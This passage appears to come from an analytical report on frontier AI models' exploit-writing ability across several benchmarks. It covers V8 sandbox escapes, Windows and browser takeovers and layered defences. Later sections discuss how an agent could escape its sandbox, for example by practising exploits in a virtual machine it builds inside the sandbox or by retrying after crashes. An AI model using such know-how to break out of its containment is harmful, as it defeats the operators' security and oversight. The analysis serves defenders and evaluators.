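The defences stopped most of the exploits, including all of those from the four weakest models. Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept 18%. The two differed most on V8, where Mythos Preview kept almost half and GPT-5.5 kept one in nine. GPT-5.5 did better in the kernel, although the numbers there are small. All the defences in each domain were on at the same time, so the table can't show which of them stopped the exploits.

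The table probably exaggerates the effect of the defences. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task half the time. If researchers rerun only the tasks it solved, with nothing changed, it will fail about half of them. Some of the drop in the table is probably due to chance in this way, and a second run with the defences still off would show how much. The model also did not retry, with the defences on, any task it had failed the first time.

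GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. When Mythos Preview had six hours per task instead of two, it kept finding more exploits with no clear sign of levelling off, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour. GPT-5.5 cost an average of about $35 per task, which is not much for a determined attacker.

Some of the scores are low because Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early when they judged the flaw impossible to exploit, and because GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks. Some of the flaws probably are impossible to exploit, but nobody knows how many, so the highest possible score is unknown.

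The scores also exclude exploits that used a flaw other than the intended one. Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks but used a different flaw in 69 of them. GPT-5.5 obtained it in 210 tasks and used a different flaw in 90. Excluding these exploits makes sense for measuring how dangerous a particular flaw is, but a model trying to leave a sandbox can use any flaw that works.

### ExploitBench and V8's memory sandbox

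Another test from the same month, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), examined in more detail where models get stuck. It used 41 known V8 flaws and kept V8's normal defences on. It divided exploit writing into 16 capabilities on five levels, so a model could get credit for partial progress. Automatic checks confirmed each capability without a judge. The models received the fix for each flaw, which showed them where to look. They had three attempts, each limited to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action.

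All nine models could reach the faulty code for nearly every flaw. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws took each of six models to the higher levels in at least one attempt:

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | Reached memory outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
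| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The other three models, Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7, triggered some flaws but never gained any control.

The main obstacle for most of the stronger models was V8's sandbox, not triggering a flaw. Of the eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox, on two flaws. It went on to run its own code on one flaw when Lee and Brumley let it use OpenAI's coding tool. Mythos Preview, the strongest model, which only selected partners could use, escaped on 21 of the 35 flaws that had given it some control inside the sandbox. The finding that triggering flaws was not the main obstacle is consistent with a separate test, *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.5 triggered 58% of 344 flaws in two browser engines and the Linux kernel.

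Mythos Preview's attempts cost an average of $204 each, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited when failed attempts are included. Google was offering $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw.

Both tests ran V8 by itself, without the sandbox that Chrome puts around its renderers. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares running code in V8 to taking over one browser tab. A company that isolates its agents with V8 alone has no second barrier.

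### How quickly the results changed

In the earlier Firefox test by Carlini and colleagues, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits, and Mythos Preview, released about two months later, produced 181. These are counts of successful attempts, so many could exploit the same flaw.

In June, Xiao and colleagues ran a new version of the test on 18 recent Firefox patches and counted each flaw once. Mythos Preview exploited eight flaws, Opus 4.8 two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each. Mythos Preview's result is a big improvement over Opus 4.6's, but a far smaller one than the earlier figures suggest. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Neither test included the sandbox that Firefox puts around its page processes, so neither shows that a model could take over a computer through Firefox.

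Xiao and colleagues also tested 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. The models had no source code and had to get past Windows' own mitigations. Mythos Preview took full control of the machine through eight of the flaws, at about $2,000 each, and no other model did so through any of them. Microsoft had rated exploitation of one of the eight "unlikely", presumably based on how hard the work is for people.

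By September OpenAI had a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. The scores below, which are for models without their production safeguards, come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | 70% |
| 20 V8 flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% | Not reported |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 22.0% |

Astra's perfect score means it ran its own code in all 41 ExploitBench tasks, four months after most models had failed to escape V8's sandbox even once. But some of this success may have come from memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled and used a different published flaw.

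The newer V8 flaws are a better guide because they became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on them, much lower than 100%, though some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. The gap between Astra and Sol is smaller than it looks. OpenAI says the 300-turn limit held Sol back, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

The ExploitGym scores are hard to compare with the ones from May. OpenAI used a revised version with 869 tasks and limited how much text the model could produce instead of how long it could run. It also doesn't say whether the mitigations were on. If they were off, as in the main results from May, the 42.4% score doesn't measure how well they work.

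OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack, without telling it where to look. After 29 hours, it had found unknown flaws in the browser and used them to run code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual mitigations, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release. This took another 12 hours, so those mitigations delayed Astra by half a day at most. Astra also gained full control of the operating system, in a hardened configuration, within 12 hours.

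Irregular, the company whose tests had accidentally connected models to the internet, got more reassuring results. Astra succeeded in 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But it failed against fully hardened targets, and according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, neither model solved any of the hardest challenges. Irregular's results may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI allowed Astra up to 64 helper agents and many hours, or because the two companies meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI has not named its targets, so outsiders can't check.

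One of OpenAI's internal tests has 22 targets modelled on software that OpenAI uses around its agents. Astra broke four of the five language runtimes, five of the 14 file readers and one of the three proxies that control outgoing traffic. Sol had broken only one target, a runtime. OpenAI says that its security doesn't depend on these programs, because containers and hardened virtual machines surround the runtimes. The result is worrying for operators who use a language runtime as their only boundary.

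### Memory tagging in Apple's chips

Most of these tests provide little evidence about memory tagging, which is newer and needs support from the processor. Apple's M5 and A19 chips include one of the most ambitious versions, called Memory Integrity Enforcement. It checks tags in hardware and also uses memory managers that keep different types of data apart, so a program is less likely to mistake one type for another.

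*Claude Mythos Helped Researchers Exploit Apple’s Flagship Security Feature* (Witts, 2026) reports that three researchers working with Mythos Preview got past Apple's memory tagging on a Mac in less than a week. The model found the flaws quickly because they were of familiar kinds, but defeating the protection required the researchers' expertise. This single success by skilled people doesn't show how many other flaws tagging had made useless to attackers. It suggests, though, that an operator shouldn't treat tagging as a substitute for fixing bugs.

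### The arithmetic of layers

The usual answer to imperfect defences is to use several at once. As an illustration, suppose that an exploit has to pass three independent defences, and that it gets past each of them one time in ten:

- In a single attempt, the chance of passing all three is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 1,000.
- In 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63%.
- If the attacker can keep its progress after each defence, it needs about ten tries for each, or 30 altogether.
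- If one attempt in 20 also turns up a leak that defeats all three defences, the chance for a single attempt rises from one in 1,000 to about 51 in 1,000.

The leak in the last line is realistic. Canaries and address randomisation both depend on secrets in the program's memory, so a bug that lets an attacker read that memory, as PwnEscape did, can defeat both.

Retries also help models. Lee and Brumley ran Mythos Preview through ExploitBench a second time, with occasional reminders to keep going. This time it ran its own code on 16 flaws, down from 18, but Cheng and colleagues count 21 different flaws across both rounds. In ExploitGym, the models had together solved 239 tasks by May. By August, according to OpenAI, models had solved 700 of the 898. Newer models explain part of that increase, and the two counts may follow different rules, but repeated attempts probably explain some of it too.

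The chance of success also varies a lot from flaw to flaw. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 50 tries at triggering each of the 18 Firefox flaws, and it succeeded every time on seven. How often a defence fails could also depend on the flaw. If each of the three defences fails one time in ten, but always against the same tenth of flaws, an attacker with a random flaw has one chance in ten of passing all three. Retrying with the same flaw wouldn't help, but finding a few more flaws would, and models are good at finding them.

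An operator has little control over how these chances are related, but it can limit the number of attempts. A failed exploit often crashes something. If the operator shuts down a sandbox the first time its monitor process or host crashes, the agent can guess a random address only once instead of hundreds of times. The Trail of Bits agent had no such limit because Dinaburg restarted the workstation after every freeze.

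Limiting attempts is less effective if the agent can practise, as the model in Vercel's own test did in a virtual machine it built inside the sandbox. The host would not detect a crash there. An agent could remove most of the mistakes from an exploit this way, leaving to chance only what is random on the real host. Practice wouldn't help it get past an overflow trap, which stops the same faulty calculation every time.
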